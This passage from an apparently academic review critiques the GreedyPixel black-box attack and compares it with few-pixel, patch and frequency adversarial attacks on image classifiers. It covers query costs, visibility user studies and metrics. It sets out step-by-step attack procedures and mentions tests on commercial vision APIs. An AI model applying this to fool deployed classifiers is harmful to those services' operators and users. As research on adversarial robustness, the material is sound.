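A surrogate model can also help an attacker decide which pixels to test first, as in GreedyPixel by Wang and colleagues, who argue that their attack avoids the trade-off. It changes one pixel at a time, so it has the fine control of a few-pixel attack. But it can change as many pixels as it needs and keep each change faint, so the result need not be a few conspicuous dots. The surrogate is meant to keep the number of queries manageable, while the attack uses the target's own scores to correct for differences between the two models. An attacker who obtains the target's weights can use the target itself as the surrogate and run the same algorithm as a white-box attack.

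### How GreedyPixel works

The attack begins by ranking the pixels, which takes no queries to the target:

1. Compute the margin on the surrogate, and its gradient with respect to every colour value in the original image.
2. For each pixel, add up the absolute values of its three gradients. Sort the pixels from the largest sum to the smallest.

It then goes down the list, with an L-infinity budget of ε:

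3. Take the next pixel and undo any earlier change to it.
4. Move its red, green and blue values each up or down by ε. Two options for each of three channels give eight versions. Query the target with all eight.
5. Pick the version with the lowest margin. Keep it only if that margin is lower than before, and otherwise leave the pixel as it was.
6. Stop once the margin is negative or the queries run out. After the last pixel, start again at the top of the list.

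Suppose the margin is 0.200, ε is 4/255 (about 0.016), and the next pixel has the values (0.50, 0.30, 0.70). One of its eight versions is (0.516, 0.284, 0.716). If the eight margins range from 0.197 to 0.204, the attack keeps the version that gives 0.197. If the lowest is 0.201, it leaves the pixel unchanged. Because the attack uses the target's scores to make this choice at each pixel, the surrogate affects only how soon the attack reaches the useful pixels.

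Wang and colleagues test only the two extremes for each channel because successful attacks often end up there. In AutoAttack's successful perturbations, 70% of the colour values on CIFAR-10 had moved by the full ε, but only 42% had on ImageNet, so the justification is weaker there. Still, the extremes seem to be enough. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) notes that the Parsimonious attack, an earlier black-box method, used the same restriction because attacks mostly succeed within it, and the white-box version of GreedyPixel fooled all three of its ImageNet target models every time.

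The idea of trying eight colours at every pixel comes from CornerSearch. Croce and Hein (2019) already included a version that limits each colour value to a change of ε in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*. They also considered a greedy search, in which the attacker repeatedly tests all the pixels and applies the best change. They rejected it because it required too many tests and because a poor early choice would limit the changes that followed. GreedyPixel avoids most of these tests by using the surrogate model to decide the order in which it tries pixels. It doesn't really solve the second problem, which matters most when the attacker can change only a few pixels.

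### Eight queries for every pixel

One pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 queries. At 224 × 224 it takes 8 × 50,176 = 401,408, the same number Croce and colleagues calculated for the first phase of CornerSearch. Testing every combination of changes would take far more queries, a number with more than 900 digits for a CIFAR-10 image.

With 20,000 queries, GreedyPixel can test 2,500 pixels. That is nearly two and a half passes over a CIFAR-10 image but only 5% of a full-size ImageNet image. The results with ε = 4/255 reflect the difference:

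| Target | GreedyPixel | Mean queries | Best other black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 1,997 | 99.5% (MCG) |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 84.7% | 6,662 | 71.5% (GFCS) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60.0% | 13,152 | 42.2% (GFCS) |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 37.8% | 16,096 | 24.0% (GFCS) |

GFCS is the fairest comparison on ImageNet because it also combines a surrogate's gradients with the target's scores. The others got less information from the target. Three were transfer attacks that never queried it, and a fourth, SQBA, sees only its predicted labels.

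On ResNet-50, a successful attack uses about 8,590 queries on average, enough to test about 1,070 pixels, or 2% of the image. Even if the attack kept a change at every pixel tested, the L2 size of the perturbation would be only about 0.9, compared with 6.1 for changing every colour value by 4/255. This is the best evidence for Wang and colleagues' position, since the perturbation is sparse and faint. But the attack fails on two images in five with this budget.

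More queries remove most of those failures:

| Query budget, ResNet-50 | Share of pixels it can test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5% | 60.0% |
| 50,000 | 12% | 89.2% |
| 100,000 | 25% | 98.1% |
| 200,000 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 400,000 | just under 100% | 99.9% |

So nearly all of these images have a faint pixel-wise perturbation that works, and when GreedyPixel fails, it is mostly because it runs out of queries before finding one. Judging by the mean query counts, the images on which it succeeded only when the budget rose from 50,000 to 100,000 took about 64,000 queries each.

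Smaller images are much easier to attack. With a budget of 20,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 98.8% of 64 × 64 ImageNet images. When budgets were large enough for almost every attack to succeed, the mean number of queries was 3,259 at 64 × 64 and 23,003 at 224 × 224. The larger images have about twelve times as many pixels but took only about seven times as many queries. Wang and colleagues still describe very high resolutions as an open problem.

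### Removing the magnitude limit

If a pixel can take any colour, each change does more and the attack needs far fewer of them. Wang and colleagues compared GreedyPixel with BruSLeAttack, the few-pixel attack that learns from failed swaps, under this rule and with 20,000 queries:

| Target | BruSLeAttack: success, mean queries | GreedyPixel: success, mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 98.7%, 367 | 100%, 318 |
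| VGG-19, ImageNet | 99.3%, 391 | 99.9%, 477 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 98.0%, 913 | 99.9%, 980 |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 98.6%, 1,509 | 100%, 1,620 |

The two attacks appear almost equal, but BruSLeAttack could change only 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet, while GreedyPixel had no limit. GreedyPixel used eight queries per pixel, so it tested about 40 pixels per image on CIFAR-10 and between 60 and 200 on ImageNet, and it could keep every change that helped. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that GreedyPixel is the better sparse attack.

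*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) held GreedyPixel to a fixed number of pixels, with 10,000 iterations per attack. The figures are the share of all test images that the model still classified correctly afterwards, so lower means a stronger attack:

| Model | Pixels allowed | GreedyPixel | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 61.1% | 6.8% |
| Standard ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 36.8% | 0.1% |
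| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50 | 42.2% | 5.3% |

Croce and Hein's objection to greedy selection probably explains much of these very large gaps. Sparse-RS can replace a pixel that turns out to be mediocre, but GreedyPixel keeps any pixel that lowers the margin even slightly, so under a cap of 50 it can use up its places on the first pixels that help a little. *Propose with the Gradient* also criticises it for never revising its order. GreedyPixel wasn't designed for a hard cap, so the test is a little unfair to it. But the claim that few-pixel attacks are precise rests on their keeping to such a cap, and GreedyPixel evidently can't match them under one.

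Wang and colleagues also ran the attack on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon's Rekognition, with 400 queries per image, which allowed at most 50 changed pixels. The score for the correct label fell, sometimes to zero. They show individual examples but give no success rate, so the results only suggest that the method can work on commercial services.

### What the surrogate contributes

To find out how much the ranking helps, Wang and colleagues repeated the ResNet-50 attack with different orders, keeping ε at 4/255 and the budget at 20,000:

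| Source of the pixel order | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own gradients | 86.1% | 7,826 |
| ConvNeXt surrogate | 60.0% | 13,152 |
| Swin surrogate | 59.2% | 13,242 |
| ResNet-18 surrogate | 57.6% | 13,563 |
| Random order | 54.9% | 14,149 |

Ordering pixels with the best surrogate's gradients raises the success rate by five percentage points over a random order. The target's own gradients raise it by 31, so the surrogate provides about a sixth of the gain that a perfect substitute would. With 1,000 test images, the five-point gain is probably real, but the differences among the three surrogates could be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached 100% success with every order, and the surrogate cut the mean number of queries from 2,220 to 1,997. Most of GreedyPixel's success therefore comes from testing pixels on the target, and the second model helps modestly.

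The surrogate falls further behind when the attack has to rely on it more heavily. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, the attack kept returning to the top of its list instead of working through all the pixels:

| How the attack used its list | Order from the target | Order from a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Rank once, then keep cycling through the top 10% | 50.3% | 29.9% |
| Rank again after every 100 pixels | 97.4% | 40.0% |
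| Rank once and work through every pixel | 100% | 100% |

A hundred pixels is about a tenth of the image, so the first two rows differ mainly in whether the ranking is updated as pixels change. Updating it nearly doubles the success rate with the target's gradients but adds only ten percentage points with the surrogate's, though the white-box runs may have had more queries. The smaller gain with surrogate gradients qualifies the criticism of GreedyPixel's fixed order.

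Wang and colleagues give three theoretical reasons for using the ranking. The first is that picking pixels at random with replacement wastes queries on repeats. Visiting all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image takes about 7,700 random picks on average, compared with 1,024 from a fixed list. This doesn't justify using a surrogate because, as they acknowledge, a shuffled list avoids repeats just as well.

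Their second reason is that ranking pixels by the target's own gradients would put the most useful ones first. This holds for small changes to the original image, but the gradients change as the attack proceeds, which is why ranking the pixels again helped so much in the white-box test.

The third reason concerns the realistic case, in which the two models differ. The GreedyPixel paper argues that the ranking still beats a random order if the surrogate's gradient at each pixel points roughly the same way as the target's. However, GreedyPixel never uses the direction of the surrogate's gradient. It adds up absolute values and then tries all eight combinations of signs on the target. A pixel whose gradient pointed the opposite way on the surrogate would be just as useful, provided the gradient was large on both models. The method needs the pixels that matter most to be the same on both models,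 and the ablation suggests that there is some overlap but not much.

The size of the changes matters as well. *Propose with the Gradient* proves a bound on how far the true effect of changing a pixel can differ from the gradient's prediction:

**error ≤ λ × (squared L2 size of the change) / 2**

Here λ measures how quickly the gradient can change around that pixel. Shrinking the change in each channel from 1 to 4/255 divides the predicted effect by about 64 but the bound on the error by about 4,000, so a gradient ranking should be far more reliable for faint changes than for full-strength ones. For full-strength changes, the ranking is poor even with the target's own gradients. In searches on five ImageNet models, the rank correlation between the predicted and true benefit of adding a pixel was 0.06 to 0.12. Following the ranking too strictly also made the attack in that paper weaker than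 following it loosely.

The same measurements give some support for testing all eight colours, because for full-strength changes on ImageNet, the gradient's signs identified the best colour only 15% to 23% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. But when queries are limited, using one query on a good enough colour may be better than using eight to find the best one.

Wang and colleagues also claim that attacks such as BruSLeAttack gain nothing from access to the target's gradients, which would make GreedyPixel unusually adaptable. *Propose with the Gradient* is a counterexample for the closely related Sparse-RS. Its attack still makes random swaps and accepts them only if the loss falls, but it uses the target's gradients to suggest which pixels to swap and what colour to give them. On the standard ResNet-50 with 50 pixels, this attack left 3.3% of images correctly classified, compared with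 5.3% for Sparse-RS.

### Whether single pixels beat blocks

Wang and colleagues also argue that Square Attack, because it recolours whole blocks, explores only some of the perturbations that pixel-wise changes can produce. They are right about which perturbations are possible, since a pixel-wise attack could recolour each block one pixel at a time. The best pixel-wise perturbation must therefore be at least as good as the best one built from blocks.

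But an attacker has to find that perturbation, and a larger set takes longer to search. Early in its search, Square Attack can recolour a 50 × 50 square, or 2,500 pixels, with one query. GreedyPixel needs its entire budget of 20,000 queries to test that many. The larger set is guaranteed to help only if queries are unlimited and the search uses them well. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that Square Attack was 1.8 to 3 times as query-efficient on ImageNet as the best earlier methods, which suggests that restricting the search to blocks is often worthwhile.

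A surrogate can also guide attacks that change blocks of pixels. In *PriSM*, Ntais and Avgerinos (2026) use one to steer Square Attack towards the areas that matter most, at several scales. Their second attack uses a surrogate to prepare the starting population for an evolutionary search. The two attacks needed 30% to 60% fewer queries than unguided baselines, while the ranking reduced GreedyPixel's queries by 7% on ResNet-50 and 10% on CIFAR-10. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but surrogate guidance clearly also helps attacks that don't test pixels one at a time.

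### A minimum for each pixel separately

GreedyPixel never accepts a change that raises the margin, and it has only finitely many perturbations to try. With enough queries, it must therefore reach a coordinate-wise minimum, a point where no change to a single pixel lowers the margin. This is guaranteed only after a full pass in which the attack keeps no change. Wang and colleagues say that any one full pass is enough, but a change to a later pixel can alter the best choice for an earlier one.

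A coordinate-wise minimum can also be well short of the best perturbation. Take a greyscale image with two pixels, each of which can go up or down by ε, and suppose the margin starts at 0.30:

| First pixel | Second pixel | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Unchanged | 0.20 |
| Up | Unchanged | 0.25 |
| Down | Down | 0.10 |
| Down | Up | 0.12 |
| Up | Down | 0.15 |
| Up | Up | −0.05 |

The attack moves the first pixel down, because 0.20 is lower than 0.25, and then moves the second down too. From there, changing either pixel alone raises the margin, so the margin stays at 0.10 however many passes the attack makes. Moving both pixels up would have fooled the model.

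Wang and colleagues write that GreedyPixel's result is often close to the global optimum in practice, and they present the attack as a way around the local minima that trap gradient-based attacks. In the example they plot, it ends at a lower loss than a standard gradient attack, but that doesn't show that the loss is near the global minimum. A high success rate doesn't show this either, because the attack stops as soon as the margin is negative. On full-size ImageNet images the guarantee never applies, because even the largest budget, 400,000 queries, runs out 176 pixels before the first pass is complete.

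### The missing comparison

Measuring the trade-off that Wang and colleagues state would require running few-pixel, patch and frequency attacks on the same models with the same query budget. They ran no patch or frequency attacks, though they list several frequency attacks in a summary table. They compared GreedyPixel with two white-box attacks, three transfer attacks, MCG, GFCS, SQBA and BruSLeAttack. Square Attack, which they class as region-based, appears only as a component of AutoAttack and in a figure of sample images. Of the attacks compared with GreedyPixel, only BruSLeAttack belongs to any of the three families, so the results can't show whether patches are more efficient than few-pixel attacks or whether frequency patterns transfer better.

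## How visible each kind of change is

Wang and colleagues claim that few-pixel attacks are the precise ones. That depends on whether precision means few changed pixels, a small total change, or a change that people don't notice.

### Working out the sizes

On a 224 × 224 colour image, the largest possible L2 size is √150 for 50 free pixels, because they contain 150 colour values that can each move by up to 1. It is √1,200 for a 20 × 20 patch and (4/255) × √150,528 for a change of 4/255 everywhere. The table also gives the sum of all changes and the L2 limit on a mid-grey image:

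| Change | Pixels changed | Sum of all changes, at most | L2, at most | L2 on a mid-grey image, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 free pixels | 50 | 150 | 12.2 | 6.1 |
| 20 × 20 patch | 400 | 1,200 | 34.6 | 17.3 |
| 4/255 everywhere | 50,176 | 2,361 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

The 50-pixel change is the smallest by pixel count and by the sum of all changes, but the image-wide change is the smallest by L2. This is because L2 squares each change, so a few large changes count for more than many small ones.

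Even the ranking by L2 size depends on the image and the limit chosen. On a mid-grey image no value can move by more than 0.5, so the maximum for 50 pixels ties with the image-wide change. Doubling the image-wide limit to 8/255 would also bring that change level with the 12.2 maximum for 50 pixels. Few-pixel attacks therefore change few pixels, but whether their total change is small depends on the measure. Finding out whether people notice them would take an experiment.

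### What people noticed

Wang and colleagues ran a user study with 30 participants and 100 original images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They altered the images with several attacks, showed them in random order, and asked which altered images looked the same as the originals. The results for ImageNet are below, with the average similarity scores from the main tests on ResNet-50:

| Attack | Limit per colour value | Judged invisible | SSIM | LPIPS |
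|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | 4/255 | 49 of 50 | about 1 | 0.0002 |
| GreedyPixel, white-box | 4/255 | 49 of 50 | 0.997 | 0.0006 |
| GFCS | 4/255 | 43 of 50 | 0.978 | 0.0229 |
| AutoAttack | 4/255 | 38 of 50 | 0.955 | 0.0343 |
| GreedyPixel | none | 20 of 50 | 0.985 | 0.0232 |
| BruSLeAttack, 50 pixels | none | 2 of 50 | 0.977 | 0.0616 |

The CIFAR-10 results, with scores from the tests on WideResNet, were:

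| Attack | Limit per colour value | Judged invisible | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | 4/255 | 47 of 50 | 0.995 | 0.0002 |
| GreedyPixel, white-box | 4/255 | 46 of 50 | 0.994 | 0.0001 |
| AutoAttack | 4/255 | 32 of 50 | 0.982 | 0.0006 |
| MCG | 4/255 | 8 of 50 | 0.978 | 0.0013 |
| GreedyPixel | none | 4 of 50 | 0.964 | 0.0023 |
| BruSLeAttack, 10 pixels | none | 0 of 50 | 0.876 | 0.0168 |

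BruSLeAttack, the strongest few-pixel attack, was the easiest to notice on both datasets. GFCS, which spreads a faint change over the whole image, went unnoticed in 43 of 50 cases. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Visibility seems to depend more on the strength of each change than on the number of pixels changed. GreedyPixel changes one pixel at a time with or without a limit on strength, but on ImageNet the number of images with invisible changes fell from 49 to 20 when pixels could take any colour. A limit on strength doesn't guarantee invisibility, though. AutoAttack and MCG both kept to 4/255 on CIFAR-10, but participants noticed MCG's changes far more often.

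Without the limit, GreedyPixel was still less visible than BruSLeAttack on ImageNet, although it altered more pixels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to where the changes fall. Their surrogates had been trained on attacked images, which concentrates a model's gradients on edges and textures, where changes are harder to see. Their ablation supports this only weakly. At 4/255 on ImageNet, the surrogate's pixel order gave an LPIPS of 0.0002 and a random order 0.0004, but on CIFAR-10 the random order scored slightly better. Another possible reason is that GreedyPixel stops as soon as it succeeds, so it may change only a few pixels on an easy image, while BruSLeAttack always uses its full 50.

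The study included no patch or frequency attacks. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they turned 30 people's answers into one verdict per image, or how often participants flagged images that nobody had altered. They also don't say whether all 50 GFCS examples were successes, though GFCS failed to fool the model on most images. The participants were looking for changes, so someone glancing at a photograph would probably miss more.

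### Where SSIM and LPIPS go wrong

On CIFAR-10, SSIM ranks the six conditions in the same order as the participants did. LPIPS swaps only the two GreedyPixel versions at 4/255, which were one image apart in the participants' results.

On ImageNet, SSIM is a misleading measure of how visible a change is. BruSLeAttack and GFCS have almost identical SSIM scores, but participants judged the changes invisible in 2 images for one attack and 43 for the other.

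This is probably because SSIM averages over many small windows, most of which contain no changed pixel. If the windows are 7 pixels wide, each changed pixel falls inside at most 49 of them, so 50 changed pixels affect at most 2,450 of 47,524 windows, or about 5%. Even if the similarity in all of those fell to zero, the average would still be about 0.95. On CIFAR-10, ten changed pixels can affect up to 490 of 676 windows, so changing a few pixels lowers the score much more.

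LPIPS correctly ranks BruSLeAttack last on ImageNet, but it underestimates how visible GreedyPixel is without a limit. Participants noticed this version of GreedyPixel more often than GFCS or AutoAttack, although its LPIPS score is almost the same as GFCS's and better than AutoAttack's.

Scores for images of different sizes aren't comparable. GFCS has an LPIPS on ImageNet about 18 times higher than MCG has on CIFAR-10, but participants noticed GFCS far less.

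### Limiting both the number and the strength

If strong colours are what give few-pixel attacks away, an attacker could limit the strength as well as the number. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018), in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, tried this a year after their one-pixel attack. They changed five pixels and had the search minimise

**fitness = 0.25 × probability of the true class + 0.75 × (R + G + B) / 256**

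where R, G and B are the average changes to the red, green and blue values of the modified pixels, on a scale from 0 to 255.

Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.90. The unchanged image scores about 0.23, and lower scores are better. Moving each channel by 20 levels and cutting the probability to 0.05 lowers the score to 0.19. If the same cut takes 30 levels, the score is 0.28, which is worse than leaving the image alone. The formula therefore rules out strong changes even when they sharply reduce the true class's probability.

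Su and colleagues report these results for the version with the smallest search steps:

| Network | Success rate | Average change per channel, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| AllConv, CIFAR-10 | 71.9% | 20.4 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 77.6% | 14.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 56.5% | 23.0 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 31.9% | 2.4 |

(The paper's abstract pairs these CIFAR-10 distortions with slightly higher success rates, which come from a version with larger steps and more distortion.)

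If all 15 colour values in five pixels move by 20.4 levels, the L2 size of the change is about 0.31. A single pixel with no limit on its change can reach 1.73. Su and colleagues argue that spreading the change over five pixels makes it harder to see, and their example images look that way, but they didn't test it on participants. In the AlexNet result, the five pixels changed by only two or three levels, which is probably invisible to anyone. Images misclassified after so small a change were probably close to a decision boundary already, and the network's average confidence in the new class was only 15%.

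*Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation*, by Phoenix Williams and Ke Li, avoids choosing weights. Their attack, SA-MOO, adds −1, 0 or 1 to each colour value of the selected pixels, keeping the result between 0 and 1, and compares candidates by three rules:

1. A candidate that fools the model beats one that doesn't.
2. If both fool it, the one with the smaller L2 wins.
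3. If neither does, the one with the lower loss wins.

The search therefore looks first for any perturbation that fools the classifier, then uses the remaining queries to make it smaller. Because each colour value has only three possible changes, reducing L2 also tends to reduce the number of altered values, so the search doesn't need a separate measure for that number.

Williams and Li compared SA-MOO with a version of Sparse-RS adapted to the same rules, allowing each attack 150 pixels and 5,000 queries. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, SA-MOO succeeded on 97.6% of images and changed 131 pixels on average, while the adapted Sparse-RS succeeded on 96.9% and changed 134. On MobileNet, a smaller network, SA-MOO changed 113 pixels on average and Sparse-RS 135. SSIM was 0.99 for SA-MOO and 0.98 for Sparse-RS on both networks. SA-MOO also had a lower L2, but the printed L2 values are too large for so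 few changed pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. They may be squared, so only their order is informative.

These gains are modest, and they may not make the dots much harder to see, because SA-MOO still applies every change at full strength. For example, adding 1 to the red value of a mid-grey pixel turns it bright pink. SSIM is also a poor measure of visibility here, because scattered dots barely affect it on large images.

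### Patches that blend in

Most patch attacks aren't designed to be hidden, though some researchers have tried to make patches less conspicuous. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) classes patches as "perceptible" attacks, in contrast to faint changes across the whole image.

*CamoPatch* (Williams and Li, 2023) builds the patch from semi-transparent coloured circles, so some of the original picture shows through. At 30% opacity, a circle with a red value of 1 changes an original red value of 0.5 to 0.65, whereas an opaque circle would change it to 1. An evolutionary search adjusts the circles, while simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse option to avoid getting stuck, adjusts the patch's position. Williams and Li report success rates on ImageNet similar to or better than those of leading methods, with a smaller total change as measured by L2, though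 this doesn't necessarily make the patch harder to see.

A patch can also be visible but look harmless. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) describes a black-box attack on object detectors that searches the outputs of an image generator trained on ImageNet. The resulting patch looks more like a natural picture than coloured noise.

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, come closest to a patch that people can't see. They use white-box access and a patch of 84 × 84 pixels, which covers 14% of the image and is nearly 18 times the area of a 20 × 20 patch. The attack works like this:

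1. Score every possible position. Good positions matter to the model's prediction and have a lot of texture, which hides changes.
2. Start with the original pixels in that place.
3. Follow the model's gradients towards the target class, with a penalty for changes in smooth areas, where people would notice them.
4. At each step, multiply the red, green and blue values of a pixel by the same factor. A pixel of (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) might become (0.66, 0.44, 0.22), which is brighter but has the same hue.

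With "toaster" as the target class, the attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.5% of images. SSIM within the patch was 0.94, compared with 0.01 for two ordinary patch attacks. It was 0.79 for MPGD, which may change each value in the patch by up to 16/255. (Wang and colleagues measured SSIM over whole images, so their scores aren't comparable with these.)

Dutta and Zhang also showed 28 people ten pairs of altered and clean images for each attack. The participants, who all had a background in machine learning, picked out the altered image 4.2% of the time for IAP and 94.5% of the time for MPGD. A patch can therefore escape notice even when people are looking for it. But IAP needs a large area, and Dutta and Zhang say it becomes less effective as the patch shrinks. As with single pixels, an attacker who changes less of the image has to change it more strongly.

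It's less clear that a black-box attacker could do the same. Dutta and Zhang tested a version that uses a surrogate to choose the patch's position and estimates gradients from 12,000 queries. It achieved untargeted success rates of 89% to 97% on five models, but LPIPS within the patch was 0.22 to 0.27, compared with 0.06 to 0.23 for the white-box attack on four other models. MPGD's patches, which participants nearly always spotted, scored 0.19 to 0.32. These scores don't prove that the black-box patches are visible, because LPIPS can be unreliable, but the 4.2% figure can't be assumed to apply to them.

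### Coarse and fine patterns

Neither user study included a frequency attack, and researchers disagree about which frequencies are easier to see. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), one explanation of adversarial examples is that models also use high frequencies that people can't see, so an attacker can hide changes there. *DASH* (2025) describes two attacks that rely on this. SSAH penalises changes to low frequencies, and AdvDrop removes fine detail that people don't perceive.

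Wang and colleagues claim the opposite, that changes are more noticeable in high-frequency regions. They report no test of this, and it fits badly with their own argument that textures hide changes.

Most black-box frequency attacks search among coarse patterns to save queries, which is a problem if those patterns are easier to see. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) restricted a gradient-based attack to different frequency ranges on 299 × 299 images, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. They could see the perturbation when they kept only the lowest 128 frequencies or fewer along each axis, although the object was still easy to recognise. They considered unrestricted perturbations at the same limit imperceptible. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also describes low-frequency perturbations as easy to see even when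 their norm is small.

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) instead found low-frequency perturbations imperceptible on ImageNet and on TinyImageNet, a version with smaller images. But their limit was 4/255, a quarter of what Sharma and colleagues used. They also counted about half of all frequencies as low, and their method lets some high frequencies back in when it rounds every change up to the limit. Both findings could easily be true if coarse patterns become visible somewhere between 4/255 and 16/255. Both rest on example images rather than a study with participants.

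Zhang and colleagues argue that L2 misjudges visibility when it is used to compare a continuous perturbation with one made of discrete dots. They propose a normalised version of L2 that they say is closer to human perception. Their own attack had a much larger L2 than SimBA, which gave them a reason to want a different measure, but the participants' reaction to BruSLeAttack suggests that their argument has some merit.

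SimBA-DCT's average L2 of 3.06 in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 corresponds to a typical change of roughly 2/255 per colour value, and its 7.04 in targeted attacks to nearly 5/255. The success threshold for the label-only attacks, a mean squared change of 0.001, allows about 8/255. Some values will change by more than these typical amounts. SimBA-DCT's untargeted changes are probably hard to see, but a label-only attack that stops at its success threshold may well leave visible blotches.

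## How many queries each kind needs

Measured query counts mostly contradict the claim by Wang and colleagues that patch attacks are query-efficient. Designers of frequency attacks often make the same claim for coarse patterns, and whether it holds depends on how many altered pixels count as equal to one faint wave. The usual argument for both claims is that the attacker has less to search.

### Counting the possibilities

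On a 224 × 224 image, a 20 × 20 patch has about 10¹⁵⁰ times as many possibilities as 50 free pixels, if each pixel takes one of the eight corner colours that Sparse-RS uses. The patch has only 42,025 possible positions, against about 3 × 10¹⁷⁰ for the free pixels, but an attacker can colour it in 8⁴⁰⁰ ways, against 8⁵⁰ for the free pixels.

Neither count predicts the cost. The medians below come from Croce and colleagues, who ran versions of the same random search on ResNet-50 with up to 10,000 queries:

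| What the attacker may change | Positions | Colourings | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 free pixels | 2 × 10⁴⁴² | 3 × 10¹³⁵ | 49 |
| 50 free pixels | 3 × 10¹⁷⁰ | 1 × 10⁴⁵ | 150 |
| 20 × 20 patch | 42,025 | 2 × 10³⁶¹ | 438 |
| Frame, 2 pixels wide | 1 | 8 × 10¹⁶⁰³ | 588 |

The attack needs more queries when there are fewer positions, the reverse of what the usual explanation would suggest. The number of possible colourings doesn't explain the query count either, since 150 pixels have far more colourings than 50 but need a third as many queries.

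The number of queries an attack needs depends on how common successful perturbations are. If one candidate in a hundred fools the model, blind guessing takes 100 queries on average, whether there are a million candidates or 10⁵⁰⁰. Letting the attack change more pixels adds an enormous number of candidates, but a larger share of them work. Random search needs fewer queries than blind guessing because it keeps partial progress, but each step still depends on how common helpful changes are. In the linear model that Croce and colleagues analysed, doubling both the number of inputs and the number of acceptable ones leaves the bound at about 3,000 queries.

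The size of the space does matter for some other search methods. An attack that estimates a gradient from random noise gets a worse estimate as the number of dimensions grows, which is why low frequencies saved QEBA-F so many queries. Bayesian optimisation is even more sensitive, because it tries to predict the loss everywhere in the space. Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, used it for budgets below 200 queries, at a time when 10,000 or 100,000 was normal:

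1. Query the model with five random perturbations.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result for any untried perturbation and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Choose the perturbation with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far, counting anything worse as zero.
4. Query it, update the predictions with the answer, and repeat.

The attack maximizes the log of the highest wrong-class score minus the log of the true-class score, and it succeeds when this difference is positive. Suppose the best result so far is −0.20. A perturbation that is almost certain to give −0.19 has an expected improvement of 0.01. One that is equally likely to give −0.40 or 0.00 has an expected improvement of 0.10, so the attack tries the riskier one.

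This becomes impractical with 150,528 colour values. Shukla and colleagues therefore search over a coarse grid of 48 to 972 numbers, copy each number into a block of pixels, and clip the result to an L-infinity limit. They report needing up to 80% fewer queries than leading methods at small budgets, although their averages cover only successful attacks. Shrinking the space clearly helps this kind of search, but it may not help an attack that only accepts or rejects random changes.

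### Free pixels against a patch

A 20 × 20 patch changes at most 400 pixels, so an attacker who can change up to 400 pixels anywhere in the image can reproduce any such patch, and can also use scattered arrangements. For any image and model, the lowest margin this attacker can reach is therefore no higher than the lowest margin reachable with the patch.

This argument concerns the best perturbation that exists, not the cost of finding it. It also doesn't apply to an attacker with only 50 pixels, because a typical patch changes more pixels than that. For this comparison one needs measurements, and Croce and colleagues provide them for two networks:

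| Change | VGG: success, mean queries, median | ResNet-50: success, mean queries, median |
|---|---|---|
| 50 free pixels | 97.6%, 737, 88 | 94.6%, 1,176, 150 |
| 20 × 20 patch | 87.8%, 2,160, 429 | 79.5%, 2,808, 438 |
| Frame, 2 pixels wide | 90.2%, 2,366, 763 | 94.0%, 1,992, 588 |

The patch covers eight times as many pixels as the few-pixel attack, which changes 50, but it fails more often and needs more than twice as many queries on average. The few-pixel attack would also do better under a limit of 200 queries. Judging by the median query counts, it would fool each network on more than half of the images, while the patch would succeed on fewer than half.

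The main results in the Sparse-RS paper give robust error for free pixels but success rates for patches, which makes the few-pixel attack look slightly stronger than it is. The table above uses success rates throughout, and the gap between few-pixel and patch attacks is still large.

The average query counts for patch attacks in Croce and colleagues' paper seem to leave out images the network already misclassified, judging by its other figures, although the paper describes them as covering all 500 images. One patch attack succeeded 40.6% of the time on ResNet-50 and had a median of 10,000 queries, the full budget. If the statistics had included the roughly 22% of images that ResNet-50 gets wrong without an attack, fewer than half of the images would have used the full budget, and the median would have been lower.

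Each failed attack counts as 10,000 queries, and these failures account for most of the difference in the means. Without them, the patch would still need more queries on average than free pixels, about 1,070 versus 510 on VGG and about 950 versus 670 on ResNet-50.

On VGG, the white-box attack LOAP succeeded on nearly every image with a patch of this size, so a working patch almost always exists. When Patch-RS fails, it usually seems to be because it ran out of queries before finding one.

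The ranking also depends on the search method. Croce and colleagues ran both kinds of attack with estimated gradients, using PGD₀ for free pixels and LOAP for the patch:

| Search method and target | 50 free pixels: success, mean queries | 20 × 20 patch: success, mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gradients, VGG | 49.1%, 5,563 | 55.1%, 5,879 |
| Estimated gradients, ResNet-50 | 38.0%, 6,458 | 40.6%, 6,870 |
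| Random search, VGG | 97.6%, 737 | 87.8%, 2,160 |
| Random search, ResNet-50 | 94.6%, 1,176 | 79.5%, 2,808 |

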